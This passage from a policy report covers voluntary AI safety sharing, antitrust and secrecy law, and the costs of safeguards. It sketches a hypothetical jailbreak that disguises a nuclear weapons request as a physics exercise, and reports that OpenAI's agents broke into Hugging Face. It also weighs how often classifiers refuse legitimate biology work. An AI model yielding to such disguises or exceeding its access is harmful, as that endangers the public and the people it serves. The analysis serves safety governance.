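It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to identify particular plants' faults, and then to the stricter regulation and enforcement that followed the accident. These changes happened at about the same time as INPO's early work. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in industries with few companies, almost all of them tend to join such programmes together, leaving no outsiders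 to compare them with. The evidence for INPO's success therefore comes mainly from interviews and history, while the evidence against Responsible Care comes from measurements at thousands of plants.

### How the Frontier Model Forum compares

King and Lenox suggest that voluntary programmes may need "informed outsiders" who can discover poor performance and punish it. These could be regulators, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaign groups who publish what they find. The table assesses the FMF against this condition and three others that seem to have mattered in the older programmes.

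| Condition | Experience elsewhere | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sanction | A regulator stood behind INPO. Responsible Care had no effective penalties in the years studied. | Its public documents describe no penalty for a member that shares nothing or has weak safeguards. |
| Independent measurement | A public register exposed Responsible Care's poor results, and an inspector general tracks the US cyber service. | Nobody outside has measured the effect of sharing. Researchers have tested some members' models. |
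| Wide membership | The cyber service shrank after 2020, while GIFCT grew to at least 33 members. | It has six members, and xAI and the Chinese developers are not among them. |
| Usable signals | Hashes are easy to match. Cyber indicators often lacked context. | Members can test jailbreaks directly, but they would have to adapt a finished safeguard. |

Four programmes are too few to prove that any of these conditions is necessary. Only INPO has a strong claim to have made its industry safer, and that industry had both a powerful regulator and weak competition, so we can't tell which mattered more. GIFCT has many members and shares signals that are easy to match, but without independent measurement it's unclear how much this has achieved.

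The FMF's most serious gap appears to be its lack of a sanction. The US government can act against a developer, and in June 2026 its order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. But a sanction improves safety only if companies expect it to fall on those with poor safeguards, and one of the withdrawn models, Fable 5, was among the two best protected in FAR.AI's July tests.

An insurer could create a more predictable incentive by charging a developer more if it did badly in independent tests. Publicity might also help. As informed outsiders, FAR.AI's researchers published results for named models, which gave customers a reason to ask Google and xAI about their safeguards. The Duke Chronicle reports that Michael Lenox, who co-wrote the 2000 study, named public pressure as one of the main causes of the chemical industry's overall improvement.

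The FMF has difficulty with the membership condition because capable models also come from developers it doesn't include. Its six members would be enough if they built nearly all the models that could help with an attack, and INPO managed with few companies.

The FMF seems to have avoided adverse selection, which was one of Responsible Care's problems. Poor performers had a particular reason to join the chemical programme, because membership made them look like everyone else. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this among the main obstacles to self-regulation, along with free-riding and moral hazard, in which a company joins and then makes less effort. The FMF asks for published safety guidelines before it admits a company, and its members did better than other companies in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments.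 However, entry conditions can't prevent moral hazard, because they apply before a company joins.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Even a very active exchange of AI safeguards would protect people more slowly than an exchange of video hashes. A hash works the same way on any service that can compute one, and any firewall can block a network address. But a jailbreak that defeats one AI model may fail on another, and a classifier may need new training examples and a different threshold before a second company can use it. Some of what FMF members share, such as the network addresses of a group that breaks into accounts, is closer to the information shared in cybersecurity.

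A stolen repository of jailbreaks would also be more dangerous than stolen GIFCT hashes. A thief would have great difficulty recovering the videos from the hashes, but could use the jailbreaks immediately. The FMF therefore has a better reason than GIFCT to restrict its membership.

Success is also harder to measure for AI. No one has caused a catastrophe with an AI model, so there is no earlier rate of disasters to compare against. King and Lenox had a similar problem because major chemical accidents are too rare to show which companies are careful, so they measured everyday emissions instead. For AI, the nearest equivalents are the time testers need to break a model's safeguards and the share of harmful requests that its classifiers catch.

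These are weaker measures than emissions. Toxic emissions can do harm directly, but a jailbreak in a test matters only if it predicts what a real attacker could do. Attackers also adapt to new safeguards, so a model could score better on the same test every year without becoming safer. The law required chemical companies to report their emissions, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to publish. King and Lenox thought the lack of such data would make a study like theirs almost impossible in many industries.

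The pace of AI development also makes a long study less useful. King and Lenox had ten years of data on plants that mostly made the same products throughout. A ten-year study of AI safeguards would mostly cover models no longer in use, so researchers would need to repeat short tests on each new generation.

The nuclear and chemical industries acted after a disaster frightened the public, but the FMF's founders did not wait for one. Without that pressure, the founders may find it harder to persuade companies to accept inspections or penalties. But they have time to record how well each member's safeguards work now, which would give later researchers a baseline for judging whether sharing improved them.

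## What do competition and secrecy laws allow to be shared?

US competition law probably lets AI developers warn one another about jailbreaks, although no statute or official guidance clearly permits it. An agreement to delay or restrict models is legally much riskier. The strictest limits apply to nuclear weapons information, which may be secret by law even if a chatbot wrote it. Public-records, export-control and privacy laws may also apply, depending on who receives the information.

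### Warnings and agreed delays

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", considering whether an agreement harms competition, whether it also benefits competition, and whether the companies could have achieved those benefits with a milder restriction.

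Suppose one developer sends another a jailbreak that defeats its classifiers. The recipient fixes its own model, and the two companies go on competing over price, quality and release dates. If they also agree that neither will release its next model until both have fixed the flaw, customers wait longer for new products, and neither company has to worry that the other will get ahead. A court could see that as an agreement to limit output, even if both companies wanted to prevent a disaster.

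Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer can delay its own model for as long as it likes.

A safety motive is a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling arguably stops antitrust agencies from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition.

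Discussions of model capabilities, training investment and release timing fall between a warning and an agreement. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats them as legally riskier than reports of vulnerabilities or malicious use. The FMF's agreement covers capabilities of concern, and sharing those probably carries more legal risk than sharing jailbreaks. A company could reduce the risk by describing the danger without disclosing its own costs, customers or launch plans.

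According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the FMF's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. One possible countermeasure is for every leading developer to offer a new model only to trusted customers at first. This would work only if the companies coordinated, because distillers could copy a comparable model from any company that sold one to everyone. Such coordination could look like an illegal limit on output.

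### Official guidance

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law. In 2014 they found that lawyers had been advising companies not to exchange information about cyber threats with competitors. The agencies responded with a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement concerned technical material such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, not prices, output or business plans.

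A jailbreak is also technical material, so the same reasoning should apply. But the agencies were writing about attacks on computer systems. Tricking a chatbot into explaining how to grow a pathogen isn't an attack on a computer in the usual sense, so a company would have to argue by analogy.

At the end of 2024, the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors, issued in 2000. They did so "without providing any replacement guidance", according to a passage that the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, quoted in comments to the agencies. The agencies have since asked the public what new guidelines should contain.

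In September 2026, Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and that none had asked to meet.

The department has since acted on AI in other ways. In October it created a task force, with a representative from the antitrust division, to coordinate cases against people who misuse AI (ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*). On 3 December it published a memo on how companies should handle AI and comply with existing laws. Smalley (2026) describes the memo as a reminder of current obligations (*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The department doesn't appear to have issued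 an AI counterpart to the 2014 statement. In mid-November, several experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted were still asking for guidance.

A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but a reply often takes months, according to Just Security's article. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research if companies formally notify the government of it. This protection suits planned research better than an urgent call between two security teams.

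### The 2015 cybersecurity act

After the 2014 statement, customers, competitors or states could still sue companies. Congress dealt with this in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private organisations exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law. The act also protects them from some other lawsuits over such sharing, and exempts what they share with the federal government under the act from public-records requests.

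The act is in force through 11 December 2026. It lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). If it lapses again, it will protect only exchanges made before the lapse. Industry groups warned in July that a lapse would also endanger Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and patch software flaws, because it relies on the act's protections.

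The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act to 2035 and add a definition of AI (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

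The act may not cover most AI jailbreaks. Its definition of a cyber threat indicator includes a method of defeating a security control, which could describe a jailbreak, but the underlying threat must be to the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the data on it. When a jailbroken chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, the system still works normally and nobody has stolen its data. The act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, which may be all the user has done.

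A Just Security article concludes that the act doesn't reach current AI risks. That conclusion is probably right for most biological and chemical misuse, but too broad for cyberattacks. If a group breaks into a developer's accounts, or uses a jailbroken agent to attack a hospital's network, the traces it leaves fit the act well. A classifier that detects such attacks might also count as a defensive measure.

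### Do developers need a waiver?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a limited antitrust waiver in an essay about slowing AI development on 12 September 2026. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that the three companies didn't need a waiver to do so.

Amodei and Lehane were partly talking about different things. Amodei wanted competitors to be able to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Lehane was describing OpenAI's current talks, which appeared to be about safety cooperation rather than a general agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Both could be right, since companies can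 share jailbreaks without limiting how fast anyone builds models.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI. Their complaint is based on public statements, including Amodei's comment that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company wouldn't wait for one. Similar public statements don't prove an agreement, but a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can recover three times the damage suffered. Guidance from federal agencies can't prevent such a suit, though a court might find the guidance persuasive.

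Officials from both parties have been sceptical of a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use both to keep out competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Some smaller technology companies also fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

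Kanter's answer may be legally correct, but it doesn't help an engineer who has found a dangerous flaw and needs a lawyer's permission to call a competitor. Just Security's article reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason they don't cooperate more, though it acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may matter too. The article's writers have a stake in this explanation because they helped develop the bill they recommend, and blaming the law is also convenient for a company that would rather not help a competitor. If antitrust were the main obstacle, somebody would probably have asked Woodward for a meeting before he mentioned it in public.

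### A bill for AI security

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would extend the approach of the 2015 act to AI. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the bill in July 2026 with two members of the House. The risks it covers include substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons; theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; and loss of human control over an AI system.

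Under the bill, companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without telling the government. Before agreeing to delay or limit a model, they would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the proposed restriction, but they wouldn't need the department's approval. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff says companies must give notice before any coordinated action, which is stricter than the bill's text.

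A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for no substantial purpose other than security. Companies receiving shared information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The government could still seek an order against an agreement if it showed that the agreement was likely to increase the overall security risk.

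These conditions would make the bill hard to abuse, but they could also leave companies less sure that it protects them. Stopping distillation protects a developer's revenue as well as the public, so a court might find that the commercial purpose of sharing information about it was more than insubstantial. Sharing a jailbreak for biological weapons would qualify easily, because it has little commercial value to the company that reveals it.

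Bloomberg reported in September, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. A Senate vote in July to start debating that bill had failed 50 to 46, and the debate had still not begun by early November.

### When a private company's data is a state secret

Ordinary classification rules cover information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium or enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or removed it from the category. Restricted Data doesn't have to come from the government. People often call it "born secret" because it can be secret from the moment somebody works it out.

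The government relied on this in 1979, when it persuaded a federal judge to block the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had worked from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress weapons information that a private person worked out independently.

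A chatbot could raise the same problem by combining public facts into a correct description of a weapon part. The act doesn't mention AI, and it is unclear how a court would apply it to a model's output. Its criminal penalties for disclosure generally apply only to people who intend to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or have reason to believe that the disclosure will do so. An engineer who reports an alarming answer to a manager is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure, as it did with *The Progressive*.

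This makes it hard for a company to test its model alone. Its engineers can't judge the model's answers about weapon design, and the more accurate those answers are, the more likely the test records are to contain Restricted Data. Those records may be on ordinary company computers, open to staff without security clearances.

An AI company can't simply ask a government scientist whether its chatbot's answer about nuclear weapons is correct. Energy Department rules generally forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of classified information that has become public, and grading a chatbot's answers would carry the same risk. Testing with the NNSA avoids much of this risk because cleared staff can judge the answers in a secure system and pass on only what the company may use, such as the list of warning signs used to build Anthropic's classifier.

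Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. A company can usually discuss a model's alarming answer about a virus with outside experts without first asking a government office whether the answer is secret. It still has to consider whether sharing the answer would help an attacker.

### Public records, foreign staff and users' privacy

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, so if a company describes a weakness to CAISI in a document, a journalist or competitor could request it. The agency can withhold classified information and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

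An unrepaired jailbreak would probably qualify, particularly if the company marked it confidential and CAISI agreed to treat it that way. A general account of how often a company's safeguards fail is less certain to qualify. The Schiff-Banks bill would provide only some of the clarity about disclosure that Meserole asked Congress for. It would exempt companies' notices to the Justice Department about planned delays from disclosure, but not reports to CAISI or the NNSA. The FMF is a private body, so people can't use the act to request its records, though a court could order a company to hand over relevant messages in a lawsuit.

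Under Commerce Department export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's country. A warning sent to a competitor's security team may reach citizens of several countries, and some Forum members have staff abroad. Published information, including many jailbreaks, is generally exempt. But the answer a jailbreak produces could be controlled even when the prompt isn't, for example if the answer explains how to make equipment for a chemical weapon.

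The government can also extend export controls quickly. In June 2026, it imposed them on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and they lasted 18 days. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department then fully withdrew the controls but kept the right to reconsider. That uncertainty would matter to the FMF if it admitted a foreign developer.

The Stored Communications Act separately protects information about users. It restricts when companies that carry or store the public's messages may reveal their contents. A company may generally give account records, such as a name or network address, to another private company, but it needs a legal exception or a formal demand to give them to the government. In an emergency, it may give the government messages if it believes in good faith that someone may otherwise die or be seriously injured. How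 far this 1986 law applies to conversations with a chatbot is unsettled. The company's privacy policy, state law and European data protection law may be stricter.

### One jailbreak and four recipients

Suppose a customer disguises a request as a physics exercise, and the model replies with what looks like a correct description of part of a nuclear weapon. The company could consider sharing the disguise, the reply and the customer's details. The table shows which of these it could probably send to each recipient.

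| Recipient | The disguise | The model's reply | The customer's details |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival developer | Yes, for use in safety work | No, until the government has reviewed it | Perhaps account records, but probably not the conversation |
| The FMF | Yes, under the members' agreement | No, for the same reason | Unclear, as the FMF's public definition of a threat may not cover him |
| CAISI | Yes, marked confidential | Only by a secure route agreed with the NNSA | Only in an emergency, after a formal demand or under another exception |
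| NNSA | Yes | Yes, by a secure route | The same limits as for CAISI |

The company could first restrict access to the reply and ask the NNSA how to send it, without quoting it in an ordinary email. Only the government can decide whether the text is Restricted Data, and until it does, even the company's own staff won't know whether that is what they are handling. This would be harder for Anthropic, because it is unclear whether its partnership with the NNSA survived the 2026 dispute.

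The rival can protect its own model without seeing the reply. The company can attach the same disguise to a harmless question that the model should also refuse, and show that the disguise still works. The rival learns the technique without receiving anything about weapons. It could then privately ask the NNSA to help test its own model on nuclear questions.

Each company should decide separately whether to withdraw or delay a model. If the company that warns the others of a flaw also proposes that they all hold back their next release until everyone has fixed it, they could be seen as agreeing to limit output. Neither the 2014 statement nor the 2015 act clearly protects such an agreement. The Schiff-Banks bill would protect it after notice to the Justice Department, but the bill is not yet law.

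If the reply had described a pathogen instead, the company could send it to CAISI without involving the NNSA, and the question of Restricted Data wouldn't arise. Competition law would probably also let the company give a rival the full text, subject to export controls. Sending only the disguise would still be safer, because the full text could leak.

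## Do these arrangements serve innovation, safety or both?

Good safeguards now place very little burden on most users, though the burden on researchers in sensitive fields is probably greater than the averages suggest. Voluntary partnerships have fixed real weaknesses, but the public can't easily check how much protection they give, and a company that breaks a promise faces no set penalty. Smaller developers have reason to worry about rules written by the largest ones. As of early December 2026, the US government's main safety agreement with AI developers is a one-page promise. The European Union has stronger powers, and American lawmakers have proposed several stronger arrangements.

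When that promise was announced in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that "there's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He could have meant that safeguards hardly reduce a model's usefulness, that companies can protect the public without laws that slow development, or that the leading companies can set rules everyone else can accept. These claims need separate evidence.

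### What do safeguards cost users?

The best figures come from two Anthropic papers about classifiers that block help with weapons, mainly chemical and biological ones. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on them. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

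On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant. Running the model with its classifiers also took 23.7% more computation, which was a more serious drawback. A company that spent $1 billion a year answering customers' questions would have paid another $237 million, while a competitor without classifiers could have charged less.

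Anthropic reduced both the computing overhead and the refusals in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A classifier that needs very little computation checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. This system used about one-fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that read every exchange in full. Anthropic put the remaining overhead at roughly 1%, which would be $10 million in the same example, and the system refused 0.05% of real traffic.

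These are the company's own measurements, and an average over all traffic can hide a heavy burden on a few people, such as virologists. If one conversation in 200 were about biology and every refusal fell on one of those, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the system blocked 10% of biology conversations.

The 85% cut to Fable 5's biology blocks that Constantin reported suggests that this burden was real, because Anthropic made the cut to reduce false positives. The remaining blocks cover fields such as virology and toxicology, where legitimate researchers have the most reason to ask about dangerous agents.

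Developers can make safeguards less of an obstacle for specialists by checking who they are, as OpenAI does when it offers approved laboratories a less restrictive biology model. This helps an established institute more than a student or a start-up with no compliance staff, and the checks take time. Nobody has measured how much research people delayed or dropped because a chatbot refused to help.

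There is good evidence that safeguards place little burden on ordinary users and add little to computing costs. How much they hinder biologists, chemists and security researchers depends on where the company sets the threshold, and can't be determined from the published averages.

### The case for voluntary partnership

The Trump administration argues mainly for speed. The president called off signing an earlier testing order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, CBS News reports, and the order he signed in June relies on developers' consent. He also argues that slowing AI development would give China a chance to pull ahead, according to Infocom, a Greek technology site.

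The White House has also applied this view to the states. In February 2026 it told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill from a Republican state legislator. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) explains that the bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Publishing a plan would hardly slow a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the bill's heaviest duties. The administration's case is stronger if its concern is that companies would have to write a different plan for each state.

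Defenders of voluntary measures also argue that technical rules quickly become outdated. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* likewise warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be out of date. Anthropic's two papers support this argument, since a law written in 2025 to require the first design would have locked in a much more expensive system. This is a reason not to write a particular classifier into law, but a duty to let an independent auditor test whatever classifier the company uses would become outdated much more slowly.

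City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* argues that nobody in government can or should work out how to regulate AI, and that the companies must frame the rules themselves. It quotes law professor Aram Gavoor, who writes that companies adopt voluntary governance "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". If he is right, voluntary governance works best while intervention remains a real possibility, because a government that promises never to regulate removes one of the companies' reasons to cooperate.

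Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, are favourable, with reservations. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls September's agreement "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026) would tailor new governance to address clear market failures that affect AI adoption and research, or uncertainty about the rules that holds back important development. A safeguard that mainly protects bystanders might not meet that test, although harm to bystanders is the textbook example of a market failure.

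The most developed proposal is *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. Under his plan, a government commission would license private bodies to set standards for AI developers and certify those that comply. Participation would be voluntary. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

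Private bodies could update their standards faster than an agency, and developers would know in advance what they had to do. Developers might choose the most lenient certifier, but Ball's plan would let the commission revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations. Developers would take part voluntarily, but certifiers would answer to the commission, unlike an industry body that answers only to its members.

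The protection from lawsuits would also weaken one of a company's reasons to spend on safety. In the earlier example, a $2 million safeguard saves society $10 million, and a company that bears 5% of the loss expects to gain $0.5 million from it. If legal protection cut the company's share to 1%, it would expect to gain only $0.1 million. The certificate would therefore have to require the safeguard.

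### Why critics think promises are not enough

Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that industry self-regulation would probably be too weak, because the people harmed by a dangerous model may have no connection with its developer. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made a similar point after the September agreement. He called for legal liability, regulation and changes to the developers' race, "whose costs are borne by the American people".

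Events at OpenAI in 2026 give this argument some support. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that the company ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Executives had called for faster model testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. The break-in was a malfunction, not misuse, but the same pressure could lead a company to rush the testing of its classifiers. Internal controls help little if managers can overrule them to meet a deadline.

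Outside testing doesn't fully solve this problem, because a tester can find a jailbreak, but somebody must also have the power to make the company fix it. Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

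CDT has also objected to the secrecy of the American testing framework and asked the White House to publish it. Tim Harper of CDT told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Without seeing the framework, a customer can't tell whether a model that went through the review passed a demanding test or an easy one.

Nat Purser works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers. She told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). If she is right, outside auditors will need better access every year, which a company can refuse to give under a voluntary arrangement.

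### Do voluntary arrangements avoid slowing development?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $561 billion would come from extra tax revenue, because the group expects businesses to adopt AI faster without the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

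The estimate is also of little use for judging safeguards against catastrophic misuse. The association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and state AI laws cover subjects as different as chatbots for children and hiring software. Requiring a model's developer to hire a safety auditor won't deter a hospital from buying an AI scheduling tool.

Developers have faced interruptions under the voluntary system too. No published standard had specified what would trigger the June export controls on Anthropic's models, and an 18-day stoppage without warning may harm a developer more than a 30-day review it can plan for.

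Companies also face legal uncertainty when there are no specific rules. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Courts may eventually work out what a careful developer should have done, but only after somebody has been harmed, and juries are hard to predict.

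The strongest evidence for voluntary partnership is the list of specific faults that government testers found and companies repaired in 2025. These repairs show that cooperation can improve safety without a statute, but not that it will continue when a repair would delay an important release. Nobody has compared the speed of development under voluntary and mandatory testing.

### Can the leading companies write fair rules?

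Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, thinks the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could help them stay ahead by letting them set the rules and standards for the rest of the market. Infocom reports that he made this argument in September, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were discussing a common approach to safety.

Fixed costs could favor large developers over small ones. If an audit costs $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a developer with $50 million spends 10%. The large company might support an expensive audit requirement partly because its smaller competitors can't afford to meet it.

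The content of a standard can matter even more. A rule requiring every developer to monitor accounts would suit companies that sell access to models on their own computers, but a developer of open-weight models couldn't comply, however carefully it had filtered its training data. There is a safety reason to treat the two differently, since nobody can recall a published model. But a standard based on how easily a person could get dangerous help, rather than on whether the developer uses a particular monitoring system, would give the open-weight developer a chance to pass.

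Gomez competes with these companies, so his motives deserve the same scrutiny as theirs. But CDT, which doesn't sell models, also warned in September about "regulatory moats" and about industry capturing its overseers. It added that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may not address harm to civil rights.

Exempting small developers is a good way for supporters of common rules to answer the complaint about cost. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would cover only companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and would scale duties to the size of the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one sponsor, Scott Franklin, as saying the bill recognises that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

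A company that is exempt today because it falls below the threshold may cross it next year and find that its larger competitors have already designed the tests around their own products. To have a say in the rules, smaller developers would need seats on the committee, or at least a chance to comment on public drafts.

Gomez doesn't seem to object to common commitments in themselves. In November, Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, together with Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the governments of six countries. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises.

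In Infocom's report, Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, says that the companies' motives need careful reading, but that recent security incidents have made a more responsible attitude necessary anyway. A rule can help its author commercially and still be a good rule, so people with no stake in the market need to check which parts help the author and which make it a good rule.

### Does sharing weaken the reward for inventing safeguards?

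A company that shares its best safeguards with competitors may have less reason to develop new ones. Suppose a developer can spend $30 million on a better classifier and expects $40 million in extra profit over two years, because customers like the faster answers and fewer refusals. If competitors get the classifier after six months, the developer may keep only a quarter of that profit, or $10 million, which would not cover the $30 million investment.

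The developer's competitors could solve this by contributing. If four of them each paid $6 million, the developer would have $34 million in all and would again come out ahead, and each competitor would get the classifier for much less than it cost to develop. A common research fund would work in a similar way. Agreeing to wait a year before sharing would also preserve some of the reward, but it would leave weaker models exposed that year.

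This problem is much smaller for most of what the Frontier Model Forum says its members share. Customers don't choose a chatbot because its developer knows about more jailbreaks or has a longer list of warning signs from a government agency, so a company gives up very little profit by sharing them. The commercial value is mostly in the engineering that makes a classifier cheap and accurate, which gives companies a reason to keep that engineering secret.

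Anthropic published the methods behind both of its classifier systems, even though it risked losing an advantage. Other companies responded unevenly. FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 found that two leading models were still open to attacks that publicly described methods could have prevented. At least for now, companies' failure to use published methods looks like a bigger problem than any loss of incentive to invent new ones.

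### Who decides, who checks and what follows a breach

The arrangements in force or under discussion differ most in what happens when a company does not comply. The table compares them as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What follows a breach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Each company, within four broad commitments | An internal team, an outside auditor hired by the company, and a board committee | No set penalty | Signed in September, with the first deadline on 31 December |
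| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | An industry body | Auditors it certifies, and possibly its own testers | Not yet set out | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress | Independent auditors | Depends on the revised text | Under revision in the House |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Congress and the Department of Homeland Security | The department | Shutdown orders and fines of up to $20 million a day | In committee |
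| California's November proposals | The state | Independent testers | The state could order a shutdown in an emergency | Recommendations, though two related laws are in place |
| EU AI Act | EU law, supported by a code of practice | The European Commission | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw a model | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |

#### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the press has also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results.

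The controls are meant to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems on their own. National Law Review's account doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The agreement sets no technical standard for the auditors to apply, so two auditors could examine equally weak classifiers and reach opposite conclusions.

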